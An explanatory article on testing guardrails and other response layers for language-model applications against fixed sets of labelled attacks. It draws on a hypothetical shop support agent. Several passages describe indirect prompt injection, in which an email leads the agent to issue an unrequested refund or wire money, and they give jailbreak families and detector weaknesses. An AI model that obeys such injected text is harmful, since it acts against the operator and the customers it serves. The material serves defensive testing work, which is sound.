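# Testing guard modes and other LLM response layers on fixed sets of attacks

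## What response layers and attack fixtures are

A response layer is the part of an application that sits outside its main language model, checks the text going in or coming out, and determines what happens to that text. It may log a suspicious message, mask part of it, block it or pass it to a person. Developers also call these layers guardrails or safeguards. A large language model is a program that has learned from a vast body of text to produce more text. Developers add response layers because the model takes instructions in ordinary language, and some of those instructions come from attackers.

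A team can test how well a layer works by collecting known attacks and harmless messages, labeling each one, and replaying them all under every setting the layer offers. The stored cases are called fixtures. "Guard modes" is a descriptive name for the settings, such as off, detect only, mask and block; the industry has no standard term. Most of this method carries over from ordinary software testing, but a language model can answer the same input differently on different runs, which ordinary software seldom does.

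### A support assistant and the attacks on it

Suppose an online shop runs a customer-support assistant that talks to customers in a chat window and can also read the shop's support inbox, look up orders and issue refunds. The shop rents the underlying model from an outside developer and adds a system prompt and a set of tools. The system prompt contains instructions that the application places before every conversation, such as to answer questions about orders and to refund only goods returned within thirty days. The tools are functions in the shop's software that the model can call. The model only produces text, but when that text is a call to the refund tool, the software runs the call and issues the refund. Developers call an application that chooses its own steps and tools an agent. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* uses nearly the same example in its advice on guardrails,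 with a message that tries to get an agent to refund $1,000.

A jailbreak is an input by which a user tries to get a model to produce what its developer forbids, as when a customer tries to get instructions for a weapon through the shop's chat window. Prompt injection targets the application instead. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* describes it as untrusted text entering an AI system and attempting to override the system's instructions. The injection is direct if the customer types the text into the chat, for example to override the shop's thirty-day rule and trigger a refund. Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, instead treat jailbreaks as one route to prompt injection. Because usage varies, anyone who merges attack collections from two sources has to check what each source meant by its labels.

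Prompt injection is indirect when the text arrives in a document, an email or the result of a tool call, so the attacker never opens the chat window. For example, an attacker sends a support inbox an email containing a passage addressed to the assistant. When an employee asks for a summary of the day's complaints, the assistant reads that passage too. If the attack works, the assistant acts on the passage as though the employee had asked. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives a similar example and notes that the attack scales easily, since one email sent to a thousand inboxes can compromise every agent that summarises it. Vissers and Van hamme (2026) report this weakness in a real product in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, a security vendor's account of its own work. Text from a third party could turn the bank's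 assistant into a channel for phishing.

Testers group attacks into families by shared technique or source. Role-play jailbreaks are one family, and the entries to a particular attack competition could be another.

### Where the layer sits

The shop's assistant has four natural places for a check: on the customer's message before the model sees it, on an email before the model reads it, on a tool call before the software runs it, and on the reply before the customer receives it. At each place, a component called a detector scores the text or labels it as attack or benign, and the guard mode determines what happens after that verdict.

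Anthropic uses two of these places in its coding agent. One check inspects tool results before the model acts on them, and a second blocks dangerous tool calls before they run. Anthropic argues that an attack would have to defeat both independently. How much the second check adds depends on whether the two tend to miss the same attacks. For example, a well-disguised email might get past the first check, and the refund it triggers might look routine enough to get past the second. If many attacks get past both checks this way, the second adds little. A team can measure the overlap by replaying the same attacks with each check on alone and then with both on.

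In safety training, a different kind of defence, the developer adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that training sets, so that the model itself tends to decline harmful requests. The shop gets this behaviour with the model and cannot turn it off. A response layer is separate from the weights, so the shop can switch it off for a test, tighten it or replace it without changing the model. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of defences against jailbreaks, defines guardrails as external mechanisms that monitor and control a model's interactions. "External" applies loosely, since some of the guardrails in the survey read the model's internal signals while it runs, though they do not change the model.

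Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 clearly show the separation between a model and its response layers, because they have identical weights but different safeguards. Fable, the version on general release, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser ones and is for vetted users. When one of Fable's blocking classifiers fires, the system can hand the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers instead, so a blocked request doesn't always produce an error message.

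A system with safety training and a response layer still needs ordinary access control. If the refund tool cannot pay out more than $50 without a manager's approval, that limit holds no matter how persuasive the email is. OpenAI recommends combining guardrails with authentication and strict access controls, and it lists large refunds among the actions that should go to a person until there is more confidence in the agent.

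### What a fixture contains

Programmers have long kept regression tests. When someone finds a bug, they store the input that caused it together with the correct result. The test suite runs that input again after every code change, and the test fails if the bug has returned.

A fixture for a response layer works the same way. It holds an input, the context it arrives in, and the expected verdict. For the shop, one fixture might hold an email with an injected request for a refund, the order record the assistant would see next to it, and the label "attack". A fixture set is a versioned collection of these. It needs harmless cases as well as attacks, because a layer that blocks every email would get a perfect score on attacks alone. The most useful harmless cases, which testers call hard benign cases, resemble attacks. A customer who writes "please ignore my last email and refund the other order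 instead" is making an ordinary request in words that a crude detector may well flag.

Over-blocking is a risk even for a large developer. Anthropic says that for an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, it chose a wide safety margin around forbidden requests and accepted that more harmless requests would fall inside it. A shop that loses customers over blocked refund requests might prefer a narrower margin, but it can only make that choice if its fixtures measure both missed attacks and wrongly blocked requests.

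The analogy with software testing is weakest when tests are repeated. A function that adds two numbers gets the same test result every time, but a language model samples its output, so an injected email may fail nine times and succeed on the tenth. Testers therefore often report a rate over repeated attempts. On one set of stored indirect injections, Fable 5.1 had an attack success rate (the share of attacks that achieve their aim against the whole system) of 0.1% when the attacker had one attempt and 1.0% with fifteen.

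### Why the same attacks run with the layer off

Wang and colleagues state the condition for a successful jailbreak formally. Let P be the prompt, R the model's response and G the attacker's harmful goal. For a guardrail that checks prompts, the attack succeeds if and only if

Assess(P) = allow and Judge(R, G) = True.

Assess is the guardrail's verdict, and Judge tests whether the response meets the goal. For a guardrail that checks outputs, Assess(R) replaces Assess(P). Either way, an attack succeeds only if both defences fail, so it is unclear from a failed attack which one stopped it.

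An invented example shows why this matters. The shop replays 100 attacks, and they divide as follows.

| | Model alone would comply | Model alone would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Detector flags the attack | 12 | 58 |
| Detector misses the attack | 8 | 22 |

With the layer set to block, only the eight attacks in the lower left succeed, so the shop could accurately report that its assistant stopped 92% of attacks. That figure describes the whole assistant, not just the layer. The detector flagged 70 of the 100 attacks, a 70% detection rate, but 58 of those would have failed anyway. With the layer off, 20 attacks succeed, so the layer's contribution is the drop from 20 to eight. The shop needs the 92% figure to know how exposed it is and the drop to know how much the layer helps. If it later moves to a model that refuses more attacks by itself, the share of attacks stopped can rise while the detector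 gets worse, and a team that tests only with the layer on will not notice.

Published results show that how much a layer helps can differ widely from how secure the system is. VentureBeat reported figures from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which is now several releases old. In a constrained coding environment, a prompt injection attack failed on all 200 attempts without safeguards, so a layer could not have improved the result. In an environment where the model operated a graphical interface, attackers with 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The safeguards prevented a little over a quarter of the successes, but attackers still got through more than half the time.

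A report should also say exactly which safeguards were still running when a guard was "off". The external tests of Fable 5.1 ran without any safeguard specific to prompt injection, but the general blocking classifiers stayed on. They passed the work to the older Opus 4.8 in 23% of runs, and in about half of runs in coding scenarios. This did not distort the result, because attacks succeeded about equally rarely against either model (0.06% and 0.07% of runs), but it easily could have. The two models could be compared only because there was a record of which one answered in each run.

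### Red teaming and benchmarking

Red teaming means attacking one's own system to find its failures, while benchmarking means running a fixed set of known cases and counting the results. Replaying fixtures is benchmarking, even when every fixture was first found by red teaming.

NVIDIA's *Defining LLM Red Teaming*, which draws on interviews with dozens of practitioners, distinguishes red teaming from benchmarking. Red teamers look for novelty and are not interested in repeatability, because a single failure is enough to prove that it can happen. A benchmark, by contrast, "can never indicate security", because developers can patch a model against the public prompts or train it on them. A perfect score therefore proves little, though a low score still reveals weaknesses.

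That asymmetry holds for claims about security in general, but it understates the value of a regression test, which has the narrower purpose of checking whether a known hole has reopened. When the shop's stored refund attack fails after an update, the shop knows that this hole has not reopened in that test. NVIDIA's own practice is compatible with this use. The company stores exploits its people have found and replays them against other models through garak, an open-source tool that covers more than 120 categories of vulnerability.

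Moving an attack from the first activity to the second can bias comparisons between models. Gray Swan, a security company, runs public competitions in which people try to inject instructions into leading models. It built a benchmark of 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios from the entries, choosing attacks that transferred well between models. Models that had been targets in the competitions tend to score worse on the benchmark because contestants wrote their attacks for those models. Anthropic therefore reports results only for models that were not targets. If the shop collected fixtures by attacking its current assistant and then used them to compare that assistant with a replacement, the replacement would have an unfair advantage for the same reason.

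Every fixture is a static attack, which means it is fixed before the test of the defence begins. A stored file cannot be an adaptive attack, which changes in response to how the defence behaves.

### An earlier attempt, and two meanings of training

Computer security faced these problems a generation ago with intrusion detection systems, programs that watch networks and machines for signs of a break-in. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tested such systems in 1998 and 1999 for DARPA, the US defence research agency. *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems*, by Lippmann, Fried and colleagues, describes the first round. The laboratory simulated the traffic of an air force base, gave six research groups seven weeks of it with the attacks labelled, and scored their systems on two more weeks without labels. At ten false alarms a day, the best systems caught between 63% and 93% of old attacks, depending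 on the category, but under 25% of new ones in two of the four categories. *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, by Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, reports that in the second round ten of the 58 attack types were missed by every system. In a 2000 critique, *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, McHugh accepted the poor results on new attacks but argued that the false-alarm figures deserved little weight, because nobody had shown that the simulated harmless traffic set off false alarms at the rate real traffic would. McHugh also objected that the attack mix was unrealistic, with probes no more common than kinds of attack that are far rarer in practice, and that developers could tune their systems to that mix. Finally, McHugh showed that when attacks are rare, even a low false positive rate (the share of harmless cases flagged) can produce far more false alarms than true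 ones. With 20 intrusions in a million decisions, a detector that catches every intrusion but has a 0.1% false positive rate raises about 1,000 false alarms alongside the 20 true ones. A response layer's benign fixtures serve the same purpose as the simulated harmless traffic, so McHugh's objection to that traffic applies to them too.

More than 90 sites downloaded all or part of the 1998 DARPA collection, and Lippmann and colleagues found that people were using it to develop detection systems, to evaluate them, and to train security analysts. "Red-team training" is similarly ambiguous today. It can mean an exercise in which people build skill at attacking a system, and NVIDIA counts a pool of such skill among the benefits of its own red teaming. It can also mean changing a detector by training it on recorded attacks as labelled examples.

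One corpus can serve both purposes without harm to the people in the exercise. But if the shop's red team writes 200 hostile emails for an exercise, and an engineer adds them to the detector's training data, the detector may pass a test that uses those emails as fixtures only because it was trained on them. Training can also help a detector catch new attacks that resemble the ones it was trained on. Zizzo and colleagues trained a simple word-based classifier on part of several public attack collections, and it caught 62% of the unseen attacks from those collections but only 40% of attacks from collections that were new to it. Testers therefore need a held-out set, which consists of fixtures that nobody has used to train or tune the detector.

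## How a response layer detects an attack and acts on it

When an email containing an injected refund request arrives in the shop's support inbox, the response layer processes it before the assistant reads it. The layer normalises the text, scores it, compares the score with a threshold, acts on the result and records what it did. Products differ mostly in how they produce the score. The settings a team changes between tests mostly control the threshold and the action.

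### One email through the layer

Normalising means converting different encodings of the same text to one form. An email can contain irregular spacing, invisible characters or look-alike letters from another alphabet, and any of these can lower the score of an attack that the detector would otherwise catch. Some detectors handle part of this themselves. For example, according to *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, Meta's documentation for a small open classifier, Meta modified the tokenizer (which splits text into the pieces a model reads) to resist inserted whitespace and fragmented words. The layer should also keep the original text, because the main model may still receive it and anyone investigating the case will need it.

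The detector then returns a score s, often between 0 and 1, and the layer flags the email if s > t, where t is the threshold. If the email scores 0.83, the layer flags it at a threshold of 0.5 and lets it through at 0.9. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless messages. A threshold chosen for one detector is a poor guide for another, because some detectors give almost every message a score close to 0 or 1. In the examples in Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, a plain greeting scores 0.001 and a blunt attempt to override instructions scores 1.000. With such scores, moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 may change few verdicts.

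What the layer does next depends on the guard mode. It should record the score, the threshold, the detector's version, the mode and the action so that testers can reconstruct what happened. Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, a commercial response layer from Amazon Web Services (AWS), can return a trace for each request. According to AWS's *Test your guardrail*, the trace includes each filter's confidence and action, the processing time, and how many of the total characters the layer checked. The character count is easy to overlook, but it can show that part of a prompt went unchecked. Bedrock lets developers tag the parts of a prompt that they want checked. If someone tags the customer's message but forgets the email that contains the attack, the trace will show no attack because the layer didn't check the email.

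### Pattern rules and small classifiers

A pattern rule looks for a fixed string or shape of text, such as sixteen digits laid out like a payment card number. It returns a match or no match, usually with the position. Rules take very little compute, and anyone can see why one fired. They work best when the target has a fixed form. They miss attacks phrased in new words, as Wang and colleagues note in their survey, and they misfire on innocent text that happens to match, such as a customer's request that a shop ignore an earlier email.

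Some detectors compute a single statistic instead of matching a fixed pattern. A perplexity filter measures how improbable a text looks to a language model, on the theory that machine-generated attack strings read like gibberish. When Wang and colleagues tried one against nine kinds of jailbreak, it caught 38% of the attacks with gibberish endings and none of the other eight kinds, which were all in readable language.

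A small fine-tuned classifier learns from labelled examples to distinguish attacks from ordinary text. Prompt Guard 2, listed as the current version on Meta's developer site, comes in sizes of 86 million and 22 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), both much smaller than a chat model. It labels a passage benign or malicious without needing instructions or a policy.

Meta applies the label "malicious" only to text that explicitly attempts to override earlier instructions, whether or not the request is harmful or likely to work. The first version also had an "injection" label for text that might cause a model to follow instructions by accident, but Meta dropped it as too broad to be useful. An email that poses as a routine refund request may not try to override anything, so the shop could fail to detect it.

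Meta tested the classifiers on a private benchmark built from datasets that it had not used in training. At a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts, the 86-million-parameter version caught 97.5% of English attacks, the smaller one caught 88.7%, and the first version of Prompt Guard caught 21.2%. The gap was much smaller on AUC, a common summary of performance across all thresholds, where 1 is perfect. The first version scored 0.987 and its successor 0.998. A deployed layer runs at a single threshold, so similar AUC scores can hide a large difference in how many attacks it catches. Meta credits the improvement to a change in the training objective that discourages the model from fitting its harmless examples too closely.

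Prompt Guard 2 reads at most 512 tokens at a time, which is a few hundred words of English. Meta recommends splitting longer inputs into segments and scanning them in parallel, but each added segment is another chance for a false alarm. If each segment of a harmless email has a 1% chance of setting off the detector, and the errors are independent, a ten-segment email has about a 9.6% chance of setting it off (1 − 0.99¹⁰). The errors in one email probably aren't independent, so the real figure may be lower. Even so, a threshold that suits short chat messages can be too low for long emails.

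### Guard models and general judges

A guard model is a language model fine-tuned to judge text against a written policy. Meta released Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion parameters, on 29 April 2025, according to NVIDIA's *llama guard 4 12b* (2025), and Meta's site lists no later version. As Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* explains, the application gives the model a list of forbidden categories, the conversation, and an instruction to assess only the last message. The model answers "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the categories involved. Developers can rewrite the categories without retraining the model.

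The layer has to convert that answer from a word to a number before it can apply a threshold. Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, which covers an earlier version, gives the usual conversion. The layer uses the probability of the answer's first token as the probability that the text is unsafe.

The fourteen default categories range from violent crimes to code interpreter abuse, but they don't include prompt injection. The model might classify a polite injected request for a refund as fraud under "non-violent crimes", or it might reasonably classify it as safe. The safe verdict would be correct under the policy even though the attack succeeded. A fixture labelled "attack" is therefore a fair test of a guard model only if the model's policy covers that attack.

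Qwen3Guard, from the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, has a jailbreak category that applies only to inputs. Besides "safe" and "unsafe", it has a third label, "controversial", for text whose harmfulness depends on the application. The developers trained some models that leaned strict and others that leaned lenient, and gave this label to training examples on which the two kinds disagreed. An application can treat controversial text as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

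The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives F1 scores for both modes on the same datasets. F1 combines the share of unsafe prompts that the detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct. On the Aegis dataset, the largest model scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's moderation dataset the order reversed, with 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. The model was the same, but the people who labelled the two datasets used different standards for what counts as unsafe. The report's headline average of 90.0 on English prompts uses the better mode's score on each dataset. A deployed layer has to pick one mode, and either mode averages about 86 over the seven datasets, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, a rival guard model tested in the same comparison.

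IBM's Granite Guardian takes a criterion written in plain language, such as "the message contains personal information," and returns yes or no. The newest version, 4.1, can return either a fast score or a full reasoning trace, according to Ollama's *Granite Guardian 4.1*.

That trace takes longer to produce, according to *GraniteGuardian*, Mozilla.ai's documentation for a software wrapper around the model. The wrapper treats "yes" as a violation, so a developer who writes the criterion as "the message is safe" will get every verdict backwards. Running a few fixtures with obvious answers would reveal the mistake.

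Granite Guardian can also check a tool call against the user's request and the list of available tools. IBM built this check to find the main model's own errors, such as using a parameter that the tool does not have. It might also flag a refund that the customer never asked for, but that is not its stated purpose. IBM trained and tested the model only in English, and it recommends much smaller models for applications that need fast responses.

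A team can also prompt a general model to act as judge instead of using a specialised one. This takes no training data, and the team can change the policy by editing the prompt. SelfDefend, one of the systems that Wang and colleagues tested, runs a second model alongside the main one and prompts it either to point out the harmful part of a request or to summarise the request's intent and then judge it. The version that looked for harmful parts wrongly flagged 22.1% of a set of harmless prompts written to look toxic, the highest rate in the study.

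Guard models and judges are language models that read text an attacker wrote, so the text could instruct them as well as the assistant. Rules do not have this weakness. Wang and colleagues ran 203 injection samples against such guardrails, and none of the guardrails followed the injected instructions instead of doing its task, but they had only modest success at recognising the samples as attacks. Wang and colleagues also count Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers among the guardrails built on language models.

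### Reading the main model's activations

The detectors so far read text. A linear probe reads the main model's activations, the lists of numbers that the model computes internally as it processes each token. The probe turns one such list into a probability:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here h is the list of activations at a chosen layer of the main model, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. The product w·h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid function then converts the total, including b, to a number between 0 and 1. For example, if h = (1.2, 0.4, 1.0), w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = −0.5, the total is 2.4 − 0.4 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 2.0, and its sigmoid is about 0.88. To find w and b, a team runs labelled attacks and harmless texts through the model, saves the activations, and fits the values that best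 separate the two groups.

A real model has thousands of activations per layer, but the main model has already computed them, so the probe adds only a few thousand multiplications. A guard model with billions of parameters has to process the whole text again. The probe needs so little computation that it is practical to check every token while the model writes. *NExT-Guard* (2026) describes a monitor of this kind called SCM, which typically applies lightweight probes to partial outputs. In that paper's tests, a reply counts as unsafe if the monitor triggers at any point, so long replies give it more chances to raise a false alarm, just as long emails do for Prompt Guard.

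A probe needs access to the activations, which the shop does not have because it rents its model. It works only with the model that produced its training data, so a new model version needs a new probe. Since a probe is only a weighted sum, it can learn whatever most easily separates the two groups in the training data. If all the harmless examples were short chat messages and all the attacks were long emails, it could learn to detect long emails instead of attacks.

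### Which part of the exchange the detector reads

An input check runs before the main model starts, so it can save the computation needed to generate an answer, but it has to judge the request without knowing how the model would respond. An output check reads the reply, and a whole-exchange check reads both the request and the reply. Llama Guard 4 supports input checks and whole-exchange checks. Under Meta's instructions, the guard model's prompt must leave out the reply when it assesses a user's message, and must include the user's message for context when it assesses a reply.

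Reading the reply along with the prompt helps most with harmless requests that sound dangerous. For example, a question about killing a stuck computer process is easier to clear when the guard can also see the answer. Wang and colleagues tested WildGuard, another open guard model, on the harmless prompts that look toxic. It wrongly flagged more than 10% of them when it read only the prompt and fewer than 5% when it also read the reply.

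An ordinary output check adds delay because it cannot start until the reply is complete. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard avoids this delay by classifying each token as the main model generates it, but it is somewhat less accurate. A more serious problem with agents is that they can act before the check runs. If the shop's assistant issues a refund and then writes to the customer, a check on the message comes too late to stop the refund.

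### Cascades

A cascade runs a fast detector on every message and passes only the doubtful cases to a slower one. If the fast detector takes c₁ milliseconds, the slower one takes c₂, and a share q of messages goes to both, the average delay is c₁ + q·c₂. The smaller Prompt Guard 2 takes 19.3 milliseconds for 512 tokens on the hardware that Meta used. If it passed 5% of messages to a guard model that took 500 milliseconds, the average delay would be 19.3 + 0.05 × 500, or about 44 milliseconds, compared with 500 if every message went straight to the guard model.

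When a cascade blocks only what both detectors flag, its detection rate is the first detector's rate multiplied by the second's rate on the attacks that reach it. If those rates are 95% and 90%, the cascade catches 85.5% of attacks, which is lower than either rate alone because an attack that the first detector misses never reaches the second. The false positive rate falls in the same way. If the first detector flags 5% of harmless messages and the second flags 10% of those, the cascade blocks only 0.5% of harmless messages. Teams usually respond to the lower detection rate by setting the first detector's threshold low and accepting more traffic to the second. Some also add a high threshold and block anything that scores above it without running the second detector.

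To keep latency low, AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* similarly recommends combining fast fixed checks, such as pattern rules and lists of permitted values, with checks by a model. A person can be the final stage of a cascade, but is by far the slowest and most expensive.

### Guard modes

Suppose the detector scores the injected refund email at 0.83 and the threshold is 0.5. The verdict is "attack" wherever the check runs, but the outcome depends on the mode.

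| Guard mode | What the assistant reads | What happens to the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Off | The whole email | Depends on the main model and the shop's access controls |
| Detect only | The whole email | The same as with the layer off, but the layer records the score and the flag |
| Mask | The email with a tag in place of the flagged passage | The assistant never reads the injected request and can answer the rest |
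| Block | A notice in place of the email | No refund, and no answer to any genuine question in the email |
| Escalate | Nothing until an employee decides | Waits for the employee |

The off and detect-only modes look identical to a customer, apart from any delay. But a detect-only run gives a tester both the detector's verdict and the main model's unprotected behaviour for the same attempt.

Masking requires a detector that locates the problem within the text, and many detectors score only the text as a whole. Masking errors are also less visible than blocking errors. If the layer masks an order number because it resembles a phone number, the assistant gets the email without the number and may fail to find the order, and nobody sees a message about a blocked request.

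Escalation shifts work to staff. If the shop receives 10,000 harmless messages a day and the detector wrongly flags 1% of them, employees must read 100 false alarms a day. The shop also has to decide what happens when no employee responds. If requests go through after an hour without a response, attackers have a reason to send emails at night, but if requests expire, genuine customers get no answer.

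Amazon Bedrock Guardrails offers three of these actions, which AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* calls block, mask and detect. Block replaces the content with a preset message. Mask replaces it with a tag such as {NAME} or {EMAIL}, but works only on sensitive information, so Bedrock cannot mask an injected instruction. Detect takes no action and returns the findings in the trace. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces new capabilities to safely build generative AI applications* (2025) introduced detect mode in April 2025, along with the option to set separate policies for inputs and outputs, since each policy had previously applied to both.

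In Bedrock's content filters, a higher strength setting lowers the confidence needed to block content. At HIGH strength, a filter blocks content even when its confidence is LOW. In AWS's example, a developer sets a violence filter to HIGH and runs it in detect mode. The trace shows a detection with LOW confidence and no action. If the developer wouldn't want to block that text, they lower the strength to MEDIUM or LOW and run the test again. They turn on blocking only once the results look right.

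On 16 June 2026, AWS added InvokeGuardrailChecks, an interface that runs checks but takes no action itself. The reason, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026), is that an agent may execute dozens of steps for one request, each with a different risk. The application names the checks to run at a given step and gets back numbers from 0 to 1. According to AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application*, it can then block, bypass, retry or send the case to a person, at a threshold the developer chooses.

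AWS's *invoke-guardrail-checks* lists a severity score each for jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract the system prompt, but a confidence score for personal data, along with the position of each item. Severity is how bad the content is and confidence is how sure the detector is, so a severity of 0.6 has no fixed relation to a confidence of 0.6. A team therefore needs a separate threshold for each check, and its own fixtures are the obvious data for choosing one. The application can also use the positions to mask personal data itself.

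A standard Bedrock guardrail has numbered versions, each a snapshot of its configuration, so a team can record the exact settings behind a test result by noting the version number. With InvokeGuardrailChecks, there is no guardrail version, and the application's code sets the checks, thresholds and actions. Unless the team saves those settings with each result, it cannot later tell whether a change in the results came from the detector or from an edited threshold.

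### A tool call blocked halfway through a task

Blocking a chat message ends the exchange, at least for the moment, but blocking a tool call leaves a task half done. Suppose a customer writes about a late parcel. The shop's assistant looks up the order, reads an email with the injected refund request, calls the refund tool, and writes a reply.

AWS shows how to place checks at three points in such a task with Strands, its open toolkit for building agents. The first check runs on incoming messages before they reach the model, the second on a tool call's parameters before the tool runs, and the third on the tool's result before the agent receives it. If the second check is triggered, Strands cancels the call and sends the agent a short notice that a guardrail blocked the call.

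In the shop's case, the assistant has already looked up the order but has not issued the refund. After receiving the notice, it may explain the problem to the customer, try the call again with different parameters, or wrongly say that the refund is on its way. In detect-only mode, the same verdict does not stop the refund, so a team that replays attacks in that mode needs a dummy refund tool. In escalate mode, the task pauses between steps, and the customer may cancel the order before an employee approves the refund.

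The check on a tool call also has less information than the check on the email. AWS's sample code sends only the text parameters to the guardrail, one at a time. A refund call might contain an order number and the amount 480, and a content filter would not flag either as an attack. The parameters alone do not show that no customer asked for the refund. AWS suggests rules tailored to the tool at this point, and a $50 limit on unapproved refunds would be one.

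### The 2025 comparison of guardrails

The most systematic comparison of these designs, a 2025 survey by Wang and colleagues, sorts guardrails along six dimensions. The first three are when the guardrail acts (before, during or after the main model's work), what technique it uses (rules, a statistical model or a language model), and how much it reads at once (tokens, a whole text or a whole session). The other three are whether it alters the input to test it, whether it needs access to the main model's internals, and whether it explains its verdicts. The survey calls guardrails that don't alter the input "static", a label unrelated to static attacks.

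The study then measured thirteen configurations on security, efficiency and utility. The security measures were the attack success rate and the share of attacks that got past the guardrail, the efficiency measures were added delay and added GPU memory, and the utility measure was the false positive rate on harmless prompts. The protected model was Llama 3 8B, an open model from 2024, and an attack counted as successful only if the judge, GPT-4o, gave the reply the top harm score. The table gives averages over nine kinds of jailbreak for some of the guardrails that checked inputs. It converts the share of attacks that got past each guardrail into a detection rate. The rank comes from a composite score that weights all five measurements equally.

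| Guardrail | Detection rate | Attack success rate | Composite rank of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.7% | – |
| Llama Guard (guard model) | 29.6% | 22.7% | 7 |
| Prompt Guard (small classifier) | 40.3% | 16.3% | 1 |
| SelfDefend, intent version (judge) | 63.9% | 15.0% | 3 |
| WildGuard (guard model) | 64.8% | 14.3% | 6 |
| GuardReasoner (guard model that reasons first) | 72.0% | 13.5% | 13 |

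GuardReasoner stopped the most attacks but came last when all measures were weighted equally, because it was among the slowest and used the most memory. Prompt Guard came first because it added almost no delay or memory use and rarely flagged harmless prompts. Its detection rate varied widely, however. It caught all 1,000 jailbreaks collected from the internet but at most 6% of the attacks in five of the nine groups. Equal weights don't reflect any particular user's priorities. A shop with spare computing power and a refund tool, for example, would care much more about the attack success rate than about memory, and would rank the guardrails differently.

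Llama Guard mostly flagged attacks that the main model refused anyway, as the detector did with the shop's 100 attacks. It flagged almost 30% of the attacks but lowered their success rate by only one percentage point. One defence, SmoothLLM, raised the average success rate to 30.3%. It scrambles some characters in several copies of the prompt and compares the replies.

The study's two security measures, pass rate and attack success rate, are hard to compare between input and output checks. For an input check, the pass rate counts every attack the guardrail lets through, including those the main model then refuses. For the three guard models that checked outputs, the pass rate equals the attack success rate in every column. GuardReasoner's pass rate was lower as an output check (14.1%) than as an input check (28.0%), mostly because of this difference in definition. Its attack success rate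 was slightly higher as an output check (14.1%) than as an input check (13.5%).

An automated attack that adapts over several turns still succeeded more than 90% of the time against eleven of the thirteen configurations, including those that check the reply as well as the request. This attack accounts for about three quarters of the average attack success rate that remains with GuardReasoner.

The study tested the first versions of Prompt Guard and Llama Guard. Meta has since replaced both, so the ranking is out of date for anyone choosing a product now. The differences in speed behind the ranking have changed less. A detector that generates reasoning before its answer still takes longer than one that only outputs a label, and an output check still has to wait for some output.

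## How a labelled fixture set is built

A fixture set can be a plain text file with one test case per line. OpenAI publishes a program that runs such a file through its guardrails. The format in OpenAI's *Guardrails Evaluation Tool* is a good place to start because it has only three fields. The `id` field holds a unique name, `data` holds the text to check, and `expected_triggers` lists guardrails by name, each marked true or false. In OpenAI's sample record, the text is a sentence containing an email address. The expected value is true for the guardrail that looks for personal data and false for the one that moderates harmful content.

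The `data` field can also hold a conversation. By default the tool analyses the whole history in one pass, but a multi-turn option processes it one turn at a time. A detector may not recognise an attack until the last few turns. If the shop's assistant had already issued the refund by then, a single pass would still count the attack as detected.

An older version of OpenAI's documentation includes a record in which a user asks an agent for the weather in Tokyo. The agent calls a weather tool and a tool that wires money, but its written answer mentions only the weather. The expected value for the prompt injection guardrail is true. No text in the record contains an injected instruction, so the unrequested payment is the only sign of the attack, and a fixture made from the messages alone would look harmless.

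After a run, the tool reports precision (the share of flags that were correct), recall (the detection rate) and F1. A benchmark mode compares several models on the same file and also reports AUC, precision at set levels of recall, and latency. OpenAI recommends testing one stage at a time, such as inputs or outputs, because a file that covers several stages needs labels for the guardrails in all of them.

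### Fields for later analysis

Three fields are enough to produce a score but not to explain it. If the shop's detection rate falls from 80% to 70%, the team will want to know whether the detector got worse at everything or only at emails, and whether the missed attacks are new. The team can keep the information needed to answer these questions in a second file that uses the same ids. For the injected refund email, the combined record might look like this.

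| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| id | refund-email-014 |
| data | An employee's request for a summary of the day's complaints, the email, and the matching order record |
| expected_triggers | Prompt injection: true. Harmful content: false |
| Attack family | False claim of authority |
| Source and date | Internal red team, 3 November 2026 |
| Channel | Document (the others are user and tool) |
| Policy version | Assistant policy 4 |
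| Expected action | Off: none. Detect only: log. Mask: replace the passage. Block: withhold the email. Escalate: hold for an employee |
| Assignment | Test |

The expected action needs its own field because a layer can reach the right verdict and then take the wrong action. In mask mode, for example, it might flag the email but remove the order number and leave the injected request in place. The policy version matters because a label can become wrong when the policy changes. If the shop starts letting suppliers send stock instructions to the assistant by email, some messages that counted as injections under the old policy become legitimate.

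Attack family is the hardest field to fill in consistently. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), a benchmark for prompt injection detectors, sorts its attacks into six families using rules applied in a fixed order. A prompt that uses role-play and also tells the model to disregard its instructions is classified only by the instruction to disregard, because that rule comes first. The size of each family therefore depends partly on the order of the rules. A team with a few hundred fixtures could avoid this by giving each one several tags.

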